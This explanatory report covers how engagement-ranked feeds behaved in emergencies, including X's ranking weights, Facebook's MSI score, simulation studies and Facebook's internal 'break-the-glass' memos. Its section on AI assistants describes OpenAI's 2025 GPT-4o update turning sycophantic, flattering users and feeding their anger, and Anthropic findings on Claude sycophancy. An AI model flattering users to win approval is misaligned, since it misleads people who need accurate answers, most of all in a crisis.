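# How Engagement-Optimized Platforms Behaved in Emergencies, and What Carries Over to AI Assistants

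## What engagement ranking measures and what an emergency changes

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) hold far more posts than anyone could read, so each company uses software to choose a small number for each user and put them in order. The software ranks posts mostly by predicting engagement signals, which are recorded user actions such as likes, replies, reshares and minutes watched. During disasters and the COVID-19 pandemic, and after violent attacks, several of these companies concluded that their usual ranking was unsuitable and temporarily changed it. People now also take urgent questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer in their own words. Assistants have no feed to rank, but their makers train and test them partly on users' reactions, so the platforms' experience may be useful to those makers.

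### How a feed puts posts in order

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the common design in a 2023 guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. A fast, rough step first cuts the pool of available posts to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions. It does so by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The system multiplies every probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, adds up the products and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest:

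score(user, post) = sum over actions of [ weight(action) × predicted probability(action) ]

Smaller adjustments follow, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

X offers the most detailed public example. In March 2023 it became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In August 2026 it released far more code, including the current weights, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that release, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The weight was 0.5 for a predicted like, 5 for a predicted reply, 20 for a predicted copying of the link, and −234 for a predicted report to the moderators.

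As a hypothetical example of how these weights work, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a notice about an open flood shelter and a 1% chance of replying to it. The notice scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 on those two actions. If the user has a 4% chance of liking a stranger's guess about who caused the flood and a 6% chance of replying to it, the guess scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.32. The guess ranks above the notice, even though the user is much more likely to like the notice.

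The weights apply to predicted actions, but people often misread them as applying to actions that have already happened. After the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, which is the report weight (234) divided by the like weight (0.5). JOPR explains that this is wrong because reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to affect the total at all. The weights also change. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each new version of the code, reported in December 2026 that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick wrote that X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and that predicted replies to such posts are described in the code as not counting. Mick could not confirm that this rule was live,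 because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

Facebook's best-known version of the formula is meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which the company introduced in 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented MSI as a way to bring users closer to friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that staff were also worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares. A like earned one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty, with further multipliers for how close the two people were. Every emoji reaction earned the same five points, including the angry face, as Nieman Lab (2021) pointed out.

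Facebook used MSI both to rank the feed and as a company goal. To rank posts, it applied the weights to predicted probabilities, as X does. For the company goal, it tallied what users had actually done, so lowering MSI counted against a ranking change whatever else the change achieved. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 and left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this shifted the reward to posts that provoke comments, but no internal document has surfaced to confirm or refute this.

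### Proxies, and how they break down

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers care about. According to Narayanan, platforms need one because they have no good way to trace their broader goals, which may include contented users, advertising revenue, and perhaps even a well-informed public, back to the choice to show one person one post instead of another. They can, however, see immediately whether that person tapped on the post.

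A proxy breakdown occurs when raising the proxy no longer serves, or even harms, the goal it stood for. This can happen without an emergency. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which led to many misleading thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time.

MSI is the better-documented case. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But that same summer, many users said in company surveys that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about one of BuzzFeed's own posts, a list mocking white people that had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. Peretti had an interest in protecting BuzzFeed's traffic, but Facebook's data scientists shared his concern. Publishers and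 politicians had also adapted to the new ranking. According to the company's researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had led it to raise its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Hagey and Horwitz's documents suggest that the score counted a furious comment as a meaningful interaction, and that people who noticed this wrote more posts that made others furious.

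More recent measurements on X suggest that the gap between engagement and interest is general. For a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values, then compared each user's algorithmic "For You" feed with their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose. The algorithm was more likely to give extra exposure to posts that clashed with a user's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up a feed ordered by their own values, and its order did not correlate with the engagement order. An audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found more toxic and polarizing posts in For You than in Following.

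These findings are about ordinary days, and a post's fit with a person's values is only another proxy for what they need. People may need a boil-water notice, for example, even if it has nothing to do with their values. The studies do show that a high engagement score is weak evidence that a user wanted a post, let alone needed it.

### What an emergency changes

Here, an emergency is a sudden serious threat to public safety or health during which demand for information exceeds the supply of verified information. (Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a narrower legal definition.) People want to know what happened, who did it and whether the road is open, but those who could answer are still finding out or may not be able to say yet. A feed can only rank the posts that exist, so if no verified post answers the question people are asking, an unverified one will appear at the top.

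After the attack in Southport, England, in the summer of 2024, a rumour filled such a gap. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker spread widely online, and mobs then targeted mosques and refugee shelters (Amnesty International, 2025).

Engagement signals also change meaning in an emergency. Fear and anger make people reply and share more, and the weights on replies and shares raise a post's score whatever the cause. A reply might be thanks, a correction, or a frightened person's question about whether the post is true. The formula has no term for truth, and its probabilities come from a model trained mostly on data from calmer days. A new post also has almost no engagement record, so the system has to rely on the post's content and on how people treated similar posts before. Engagement can still be a useful signal, since people also share evacuation maps and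 appeals for missing children, but whether useful posts gain more than misleading ones has to be measured.

In an emergency, moderators, the staff and contractors who review posts against a platform's rules, face more posts about facts they can't check, when delay matters most. Some may not be at work. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several platforms sent reviewers home and relied on automated filters. Even in normal times, harmful posts could go viral "often before we can catch it", as a Facebook data scientist wrote in 2019 (quoted by Hagey and Horwitz). Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 9 June, sets out new crisis measures for platforms and accepts that their usual moderation may not be sufficient in a crisis. The next day, after unrest in Belfast and disorder elsewhere in the United Kingdom, Ofcom sent platforms an open letter about their legal duties, according to its *Freedom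 of Information request* (2026).

### The families of override

An emergency override is a temporary change to a system's normal ranking, features or rules, made because of an emergency. Facebook prepared a set of them in advance under the internal name "break-the-glass measures". Across companies they fall into a handful of families:

- Slowing spread: engineers weaken a ranking signal or limit resharing, so that posts travel less far or less fast.
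- Boosting authoritative sources: the platform lifts health agencies, emergency services or established news outlets above the place their score would earn, or gives them a panel outside the ranking.
- Labels and friction: a warning appears on a post, or the user has to tap through an extra screen before sharing it.
- Removal: the company takes down posts or accounts, often under rules that it has widened for the occasion.
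- Pausing a feature: the company switches off something that carries unusual risk, such as live video or recommendations of new groups.
- Extra staff: the company assembles people to watch events and make decisions. Ofcom, for example, expects a temporary response team as soon as possible when a crisis occurs, and a written analysis afterwards.

The measures a platform can take differ in how much someone has to know before using them. To remove a false claim, someone has to judge that it is false, and such judgements are scarce in the first hours of an emergency. Demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it, requires the same judgement when it targets a particular claim. Content-agnostic measures, such as a limit on how many times users can forward a message, change how anything spreads without judging what it says. Some measures fall in between. In spring 2020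 Facebook reduced a boost that it had given to posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. It did this only for civic and health posts, so its software had to recognize the topic, but nobody had to judge whether the claims were true.

Acting quickly in an emergency makes over-enforcement more likely, which means removing, demoting or refusing harmless or useful material by mistake. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom recognized its crisis measures could bring more moderation errors but judged the measures proportionate anyway. Broad restrictions also hold back useful material. A limit on resharing, for example, slows the spread of shelter notices too. This is one reason the stand-down matters, meaning the decision to switch an override off and the conditions for doing so.

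### What an AI assistant optimizes instead

An assistant writes one answer for one person, so it has no list of posts to sort. Its makers still combine weighted signals, but during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most specific company account of this process. The model first learns from example answers. It then writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the signals' relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

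In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that something was slightly off, but an A/B test with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI relied on that result and released the update. This was the same kind of proxy failure as Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric. It would be worse in an emergency, when a user who asks about a rumour can rate whether the answer was pleasing but cannot yet know whether it was right.

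Feedback takes longer to affect an AI model than a feed, though. According to JOPR's reading of X's code, a user who refreshes after three minutes can get a newly scored feed, so reactions to an event can alter the ranking while the event is still going on. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so thumbs-up ratings from the night of an attack would affect a later version of the model, not that night's answers. Companies can still act quickly by other means. OpenAI reduced the April problem within hours by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Fully restoring the older version took about a day.

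OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, but says the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, told staff in a memo that the aim was 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Platformer reported. The Decoder, drawing on a New York Times investigation, linked the target to strong competition and to worry that the newest model was not connecting emotionally with users. A business target like this can affect a model without being a reward signal in training, because usage patterns are among the things OpenAI looks at when it tests a candidate model on users.

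Assistants differ in how much such signals count. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Fortune (2026) explained that Claude also critiques and revises its own answers against written principles during training, so human feedback is not the only guide. Results can fall short of these aims. Anthropic's own research, which Willison quotes, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Neither company's account gives the weights of its signals, so outsiders can't compare them as they can compare the weights of a like and a reply on X.

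A model's training ends before an emergency begins, so for anything new an AI assistant depends on retrieval, the step of searching for documents before it writes an answer. If the search returns mostly rumour, the assistant has the same shortage of verified facts as a feed, but the user sees a single fluent answer instead of a page of competing posts.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Models and simulations show what a ranking rule would do if people behaved as the modeller assumes. Facebook's internal records are better evidence of what staff knew and which measures managers approved, though the public has read only the records that leaks and investigations released. Case reports and official inquiries can reconstruct one disaster or attack in detail, but they don't show how typical it was. Measurements before and after a change come from live platforms, but in an emergency the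 news changes at the same time as the feed, which makes their effects hard to separate. Randomized experiments can separate them by giving comparable users different feeds. The largest ones took place around an election, so how far their results apply to a flood or a shooting is a matter of judgement. For assistants, tests on unfolding news give error rates for the questions the testers chose, while incident reports establish that a failure reached real users but not how often it happens.

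## Models and simulations of ranking in an emergency

### A worked example

Suppose a feed uses three weights: 1 for a predicted like, 10 for a predicted reply and 20 for a predicted reshare. All numbers in this example are invented. On an ordinary day these weights work reasonably well. A cousin's wedding photo, with a 20% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, scores 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. A shop's advertisement, with a 2% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, scores 0.03. People mostly reply to wedding photos with congratulations, so a high predicted reply rate is decent evidence that the user will be glad to see the photo.

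Suppose someone has attacked a crowd in the user's town. The police post a notice asking people to stay away from two streets, and a stranger posts a false rumour about who the attacker was.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a reply (weight 10) | Chance of a reshare (weight 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police notice | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| False rumour | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

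The rumour scores almost three times as much as the notice. Most of the replies may be corrections, but a correction adds as much to the score as a thank-you does. Even if replies were ignored, the rumour would still score higher, 0.43 to 0.25, because people are also more likely to reshare it.

Ranking by likes alone puts the police notice above the rumour, 0.05 to 0.03. To get the same result by adjusting the weights, engineers would have to cut the weights on replies and reshares drastically. Even if they stopped counting reshares, they would have to lower the reply weight from 10 to below about 0.57, and the wedding photo would then lose two thirds of its score. Ranking by likes is no safer in general. A false report that the police have caught the attacker would be welcome news, so it might have an 8% chance of a like and the same chances of a reply and a reshare as the rumour. It would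 then beat the police notice on all three predictions.

Corrections can also spread the rumour further. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a New York University research centre's reading of X's 2023 code, explains that early reactions to a post come to dominate the predictions as they accumulate. If a wave of corrections lifts the rumour's predicted reply rate from 4% to 8%, its score rises from 0.83 to 1.23. More people then see it, including more people who want to correct it.

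This shows only that a reasonable-looking formula can misrank. How often it does depends on the real probabilities, which outsiders can only estimate.

### Rebuilding X's recommender

The most detailed attempt is Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X had published its 2023 design and weights but not its trained models or its users' data, so Li and Gao trained a substitute on about a million posts from a collection of 40 million about the 2024 US election. It uses the same type of neural network as X's and predicts likes, reshares, replies and quotes (reshares with a comment added) from 18 features of the author, the post and the time of day. Li and Gao combined the predictions using X's 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a reshare and 13.5 for a reply, and chose the weight of 2 for a quote themselves.

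A simulator then uses each post's score to set its number of exposures. A post with the median score gets about 101, and a post with twice that score gets twice as many, up to a cap of 50,000. Random draws determine whether a post attracts any reactions (about 22% do) and, if so, how many. Since nobody had checked most of the individual claims, Li and Gao judged posts by the websites they linked to. "Low-credibility" posts linked to sites on a list of fake-news and conspiracy outlets, and "high-credibility" posts linked to mainstream news. Only 2.2% of the collection fit either label.

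Li and Gao trace the problem to what they call engagement fungibility, meaning that a weighted sum trades each kind of reaction against the others at a fixed rate. On X in 2023, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, even on a post that almost nobody would reply to. Likes and reshares, which take one click, can therefore fully make up for a lack of replies and quotes, which take more effort. This favours posts that depend on quick reactions, and low-credibility posts depended on them more. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reshares and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46% on high-credibility ones.

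To test the idea, Li and Gao held everything else fixed and swapped only the layer that combines the four predictions into a score. Their most effective replacement multiplies the old score by a gate:

new score = old score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(slow − θ)/s))

Here "slow" is the weighted sum of the predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate closes. A post whose "slow" value is far above θ keeps nearly all its score, one at θ keeps half, and one far below θ keeps very little.

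Li and Gao ran the simulation on 2,500 high-credibility and 2,500 low-credibility posts. The gate shifted the difference in average exposure between the two groups by 38, to the disadvantage of low-credibility posts. Two other formulas built on the same principle shifted it by 16 and 3. The gate pushes low-credibility posts further behind, although Li and Gao describe this as narrowing a gap. On the real platform, a low-credibility post already received, on average, about a third as many views as a high-credibility one. The effect looks smaller on a fairer measure that holds total exposure constant. The low-credibility share then fell by 5% at a threshold of 1 and by about 8% at a threshold of 2. If those posts had 100,000 views in total before, they would have about 95,000 or 92,000 afterwards.

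Changing the weights had much less effect than the gate. Li and Gao proved that any rule that trades one kind of engagement for another at a fixed rate ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so a search over weights covers every such rule. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, about three quarters helped low-credibility posts, and only 1% achieved at least half of the gate's effect. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 7% of the gate's effect. The best set achieved 75%, but it put all the weight on quotes, which would amount to a different feed. X's reweighting in 2026, which cut the reply weight to 5, made no detectable difference.

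In the worked example, the gate makes the ranking worse on the night of an attack. With a threshold of 0.2 and a steepness of 0.1, chosen to suit the example's small scores, the gate cuts the police notice's score from 0.30 to about 0.05, because replies contribute just 0.05 of it. The rumour gets 0.40 from replies, so its score falls only from 0.83 to 0.73. The rumour's lead grows from less than three to one to about thirteen to one, because people have much more reason to reply to an accusation than to an instruction to avoid two streets.

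Li and Gao found a milder version of this weakness in their own data. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. They also examined 851 posts to which X users had attached Community Notes, the platform's crowd-written fact-checks. Nearly all of these posts were rated misleading, and they relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would demote them less too. Li and Gao therefore do not present the gate as a misinformation detector. Adding a simple text classifier with a small weight made the system demote misleading posts more, but they offer this only as a proof of concept.

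This approach assumes that replies are a sign of thought. Li and Gao's result held under three other ways of dividing reactions into quick and slow, but they tested only election posts. Such a gate also gives people a reason to write posts that provoke replies, a problem X has already had to respond to. According to Mick, X's code includes a rule, not switched on, that would apply a 70% cut to strangers' posts that draw more than 7 reshares per 100 likes. This could penalize useful warnings, which people tend to reshare without liking. In the worked example, the rumour would draw 67 reshares per 100 likes and the police notice 20, so both would take the cut.

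### Simulated crowds

Li and Gao changed one layer of one recommender, but other researchers have compared whole types of recommender using agent-based models, in which simulated people follow simple rules and the modeller observes the results. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 200 agents, of which 7% were bots and 3% influencers. The researchers seeded the network with 400 news items, a tenth of them fake, and ran the simulation five times, for 600 steps each. An agent counted as "infected" after engaging with a fake item and could recover after 40 steps.

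A recommender that pushed whatever was popular kept 47.6% of agents infected on average, compared with 40.5% for random recommendations. Collaborative filtering that recommended what similar users had liked did barely better than random, at 39.8%. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that grouping similar users puts the most gullible agents together, so fake items circulate easily among them. The average was 26.7% when collaborative filtering instead recommended items similar to those the user had liked, and 26.3% for a content-based recommender, which matched each item's topic to the user's interests.

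The result for popularity was almost built into the model, though, because fake items started with an engagement level of 1.5 and real ones with 1.0. A recommender that rewards engagement was bound to favour the fake items. Lacking published figures, Jakobsen and colleagues based the proportions of bots, influencers and fake news on their own impression of social media. They also acknowledge that their model has no breaking news. The good result for topic matching seems especially unlikely to hold in an emergency. When the whole town is reading about the same attack, true and false posts share a topic, so matching by topic can't separate them.

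Evidence from real people is scarcer. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) first measured how 432 Americans used a list of ten news stories about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each step up the list made a story about 9% more likely to be clicked. People preferred stories from their own side, and those with the most extreme views were the most likely to like or share what they read, at 47% to 50% compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

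D'Ignazi and colleagues put these habits into a model in which each click adds 1 to a story's popularity and a like or share adds a bonus. A second setting controls personalization, or how much one political camp's clicks affect the lists that others see. They then recruited 1,534 more people to use lists that updated during the experiment. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The others were fully personalized and gave a like or share a bonus of 100, so one person who clicked and shared a story added as much to its popularity as 101 people who only clicked. On those lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme stories from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news.

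The mechanism would plausibly operate after an attack, since the people who react most determine what others read. But the experiment switched on personalization and the engagement bonus together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. In the simulations, which varied them separately, personalization had the larger effect. The experiment also included no planted falsehoods. It measured political slant, and a slanted report can still list street closures correctly.

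Some newer simulations replace the simple rules with language models playing the users. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) ran 13,835 such agents to compare ways of promoting verified news, which is close to what platforms do when they boost authoritative sources. Inserting two news posts at random places in a 40-post feed raised news's share of the agents' reactions from 1.1% to 7.6%. Placing the two posts first and third raised it to 40.8%.

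That is probably too good. With the posts moved to the top, the agents reacted to news roughly seven times as often as with random placement. If the 9% effect per place that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured in people held throughout a 40-post feed, the same move would only triple the clicks. The two studies count different actions, but language models that read an entire feed at once may well give too much weight to its beginning. Li and colleagues checked their results against a human study only for inserting posts, not for moving them up. They recommend using such simulations to choose what to test on people next.

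### A ranking that responds to a personal crisis

The emergency in Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, is a private one: a user becoming suicidal while a recommender keeps offering bleak material. Their method, RankAid, takes the relevance scores from an ordinary recommender and adjusts them:

adjusted score = relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value

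Every input runs from 0 to 1, and a total below zero counts as zero. α and β set the strength of the two adjustments, and both are 0.2 in the main test. For example, a grim thriller might have a relevance of 0.60, a risk of 0.8 and a therapeutic value of 0.2, while a comedy has a relevance of 0.50, a risk of 0.1 and a therapeutic value of 0.8. For a user with a vulnerability of 0, the thriller ranks first. At a vulnerability of 1, the comedy ranks first because the thriller's score drops to 0.48 and the comedy's rises to 0.64.

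Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested this on a standard set of film ratings. As they raised the vulnerability setting, harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten recommendations to none, and therapeutic ones rose from 53% to 97%. Accuracy fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150 on a scale where 1 means that the list perfectly matches the user's own ratings, though the researchers call the decline slight.

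The fall to zero is less impressive than it sounds, because a language model read the film synopses and assigned both RankAid's risk scores and the "harmful" labels used to grade it, all at the same time. The model labeled *Copycat*, a serial-killer thriller, as harmful and *Toy Story* as therapeutic. Nobody in the test was in crisis, and the method assumes that some other system has already measured the user's vulnerability.

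In this design, a single parameter sets how strongly the override acts, and setting it to zero restores the normal ranking exactly. That feature is worth keeping for public emergencies. The risk score is harder to apply. A film's plot stays the same, so there is time to rate it, but nobody can rate the claims in the first hour after an attack, and even if they could, some of the ratings would be out of date by the second hour.

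### What calibration leaves out

In a calibrated simulation, the modeller has tuned the settings until the output resembles real data. Li and Gao calibrated their simulator carefully, and it matched the real posts on average replies, total engagement, the share of replies and the time to peak. It also came close on a measure they had not tuned it for, the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones. This ratio was 0.37 in the simulation and 0.33 in X's own view counts.

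The simulator fits typical posts better than extreme ones. To get a good fit, Li and Gao dropped the largest 5% of reply counts before estimating how much posts vary. The top tenth of simulated posts received 82.5% of the exposure, compared with 98.1% on X. The simulator is therefore least accurate for the most widely seen posts, such as a rumour that reaches half the country in one evening. The gate also has the least effect on these posts. The top 10% were the same posts with the gate as without it, and most of the reordering happened in the middle of the ranking.

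Other simplifications in Li and Gao's simulator would matter more in an emergency than in an election. In the simulator, reach is proportional to score. Narayanan had warned against reading X's scores that way in the Knight First Amendment Institute piece on the 2023 release. X multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but their reach could have grown by a factor of less than two or more than four, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. The simulator leaves out that loop. Its ranker is never retrained, and simulated users don't pass posts on to each other, which is why doubling the number of users changed nothing. The ranker also predicts only favourable actions, although X gives predicted negative feedback a heavy weight.

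Their main result survived 46 variations in the set-up, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular setting, but all 46 used the same election collection. A modeller could change the settings to imitate an emergency, say by tripling the reply rate, and learn which conclusions are fragile, but couldn't learn from the simulation which setting is the right one to triple. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* argues more generally that success in simulation gives no "carte blanche" for claims about real settings. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) adds that recommender simulations differ so much, and disclose so little about their methods, that their results are hard to compare or generalize.

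### Where the fault lies

Researchers disagree about whether ranking by engagement is itself the problem. Theoretical work by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues treats a bias towards impulsive reactions as intrinsic to optimizing for engagement. Li and Gao reply that the bias comes from adding up the engagement predictions, and that a platform could replace that one layer and keep the rest. In their simulation, with total exposure fixed, this raised expected engagement per view by 17% at a threshold of 1. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a trial with 9,386 real users, also suggests that a different ranking need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

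The results from Jakobsen and colleagues and from D'Ignazi and colleagues fit the opposite view better, because in both models ranking by popularity does harm without any elaborate formula. Jakobsen and colleagues assumed that fake items draw more engagement. That doesn't hold everywhere, since there is evidence that misinformation spread more slowly than other material on Facebook. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured who likes and shares the most and found that it was people with extreme views, who in their model push slanted stories up the list.

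In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated 500 users, played by a language model, who could post, repost and follow one another. When they replaced the engagement-ranked half of the feed with the newest posts, attention was spread more evenly, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still followed their own side, and the link between extreme views and influence got stronger. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem comes from the loop between reposting and following, which a new ranking leaves in place. Because that loop takes time to build a network, it probably better explains who has a large audience when an emergency starts than what happens in the next six hours.

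The worked example settles part of this dispute for emergencies. The false report of an arrest has more predicted likes, replies and reshares than the police notice, so any rule under which more of each raises the score will rank it first, whatever the weights and with or without a gate. Facebook's removal of a reshare term from its score could shrink the false report's lead but not reverse it. Li and Gao's own check on misleading claims supports this, since they conclude that engagement predictions carry little information about whether a claim is true. They may be right that a better formula would improve an ordinary feed, but to put the police notice first, a platform needs information beyond engagement predictions, such as who posted the notice, what it is about, or how many users are likely to flag the false report.

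## Facebook's internal records of its emergency measures

Before the 2020 US election, the executives in charge of Facebook's feed had come to doubt that MSI, their main engagement score, worked well for political content. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity (Facebook's word for work against harmful content), and John Hegeman, the head of the news feed, agreed in internal correspondence that MSI might be "cool for cat videos" but was bad for "civic" content, meaning posts about politics and social issues. Hegeman hoped to replace it after the election with surveys of users' satisfaction. The exchange appears in *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a staff draft from the January 6th Committee, which led the congressional inquiry into the 2021 riot. For the election, Facebook kept the score and prepared a set of emergency overrides.

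### Where the records come from

Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, gathered the best-known batch of records before leaving the company in May 2021. According to KION, Haugen photographed a computer screen with a phone instead of taking screenshots, to reduce the risk of getting caught. Haugen's lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, and news organizations then obtained them. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (2022) published a first set of 28 documents in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump*. The January 6th Committee obtained a second large batch after it subpoenaed Facebook's parent company, Meta, in January 2022. Its final report had no chapter on social media, so the fullest account is the staff draft, though a few of its dates contradict each other.

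These records are better evidence of what staff knew and managers approved than of the measures' effects, because many of the numbers come without the analysis behind them. They are even weaker evidence of motives, since a complaint on a company message board is one employee's reading of a decision that other people made. Haugen also chose what to photograph, and Facebook may not have carried out every proposal in the collection.

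### The Big Levers memo

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* is an internal announcement of a test planned by a team working on violence in "at-risk countries". The team wanted to know which of three changes to the ranking would most reduce inflammatory posts in a crisis. Platformer's *The tier list* describes at-risk countries as places where social cohesion is declining and Facebook's power to amplify posts could help incite violence. The announcement is dated early March, without a year. It is probably from 2021, because staff describe a change to civic and health posts that Facebook made in spring 2020 as already launched.

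The first was a reshare speed limit, which slows down any post, useful or not, that is moving quickly along a chain of reshares.

The second change was to demote posts at a reshare depth of two or more. Suppose a stranger posts a rumour, Ana reshares it, and Ben reshares it from Ana. Ana's friends see the rumour at depth one, as before. Ben's friends see it at depth two, so the system would show it to fewer of them. This probably does less harm to official notices than a speed limit, because a police force with many followers reaches most of them directly, at depth zero, while a stranger's rumour depends on repeated reshares to spread.

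The third was to drop a term from the score. Besides predicting what a user would do with a post, Facebook predicted how much engagement would follow from other people if that user reshared it. In simplified form:

score = predicted engagement by this user + w × predicted engagement by others after a reshare

Staff called the second part "downstream" MSI. The proposal would set w to zero, removing a bonus without penalizing any post. Facebook had already begun doing this for political content in late 2019, as Rosen (2021) confirmed in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. The test would extend this change to every post.

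Facebook extended it because the earlier version relied on a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, to recognize civic posts. Staff wrote that this classifier had poor coverage in many at-risk countries. None of the three levers depends on what a post says, so they still work where Facebook has few fact-checkers and its software handles the language poorly. Staff also thought such levers were easier to defend than rulings on individual posts.

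Their third argument was about recall, the share of harmful posts that a measure reaches. A data scientist's email from September 2020, which the January 6th Committee obtained, shows how low recall could be. For automatic action against hate speech, Facebook required 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the posts it acted on broke the rules. At that setting it caught about 1% of the hate speech. To catch even 10%, it would have had to accept a precision below 25%. Out of 1,000 hateful posts, the strict setting would catch 10, along with perhaps one harmless post, while the looser setting would catch 100, along with at least 300 harmless ones. Few people would accept that ratio for deleting posts, but it may be tolerable for demoting them. Slowing every deep reshare doesn't depend on a classifier, so it also reaches harmful posts that no classifier would have found.

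The test would run for one month and cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three test groups and a control group would each get 1% of users, or 100,000 people in a country with 10 million users. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content" (which they didn't define), MSI and the number of visits. Essential content is the most interesting of these measures for an emergency, since it might have shown how much useful material each lever held back.

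The test would probably understate the effect of levers like the speed limit. Someone in the speed-limit group would see fewer fast-moving posts, but almost everyone around them would go on resharing as usual. If the limit covered a whole country, each prevented reshare would also prevent the later ones in its chain. Staff also wanted to find the best combination of levers, but with three levers and three conditions, they may have planned to test each lever only on its own.

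The memo is a plan and contains no results. Staff wrote that each lever had "proven effects", but a colleague commented that the linked data on reshare depth covered only the United States. The person who replied said that Facebook had already used the depth demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen it reduce inflammatory content, and that someone had done some analysis for India and Indonesia. The memo also rates content-agnostic levers as having the highest recall in crises like those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Neither the reported reduction nor the recall rating comes with a number. The person who replied added that the new experiment would provide more robust data, which suggests that the existing data were thin.

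According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*, a Facebook data scientist estimated in April 2019 that controls on deep reshares would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. Nearly half the views of a doctored video of the politician Nancy Pelosi came from deep reshares. Some of the integrity team wanted to make the control permanent. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said Facebook uses it sparingly because it reduces the spread of benign posts as much as harmful ones.

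### The 2020 election and the Capitol riot

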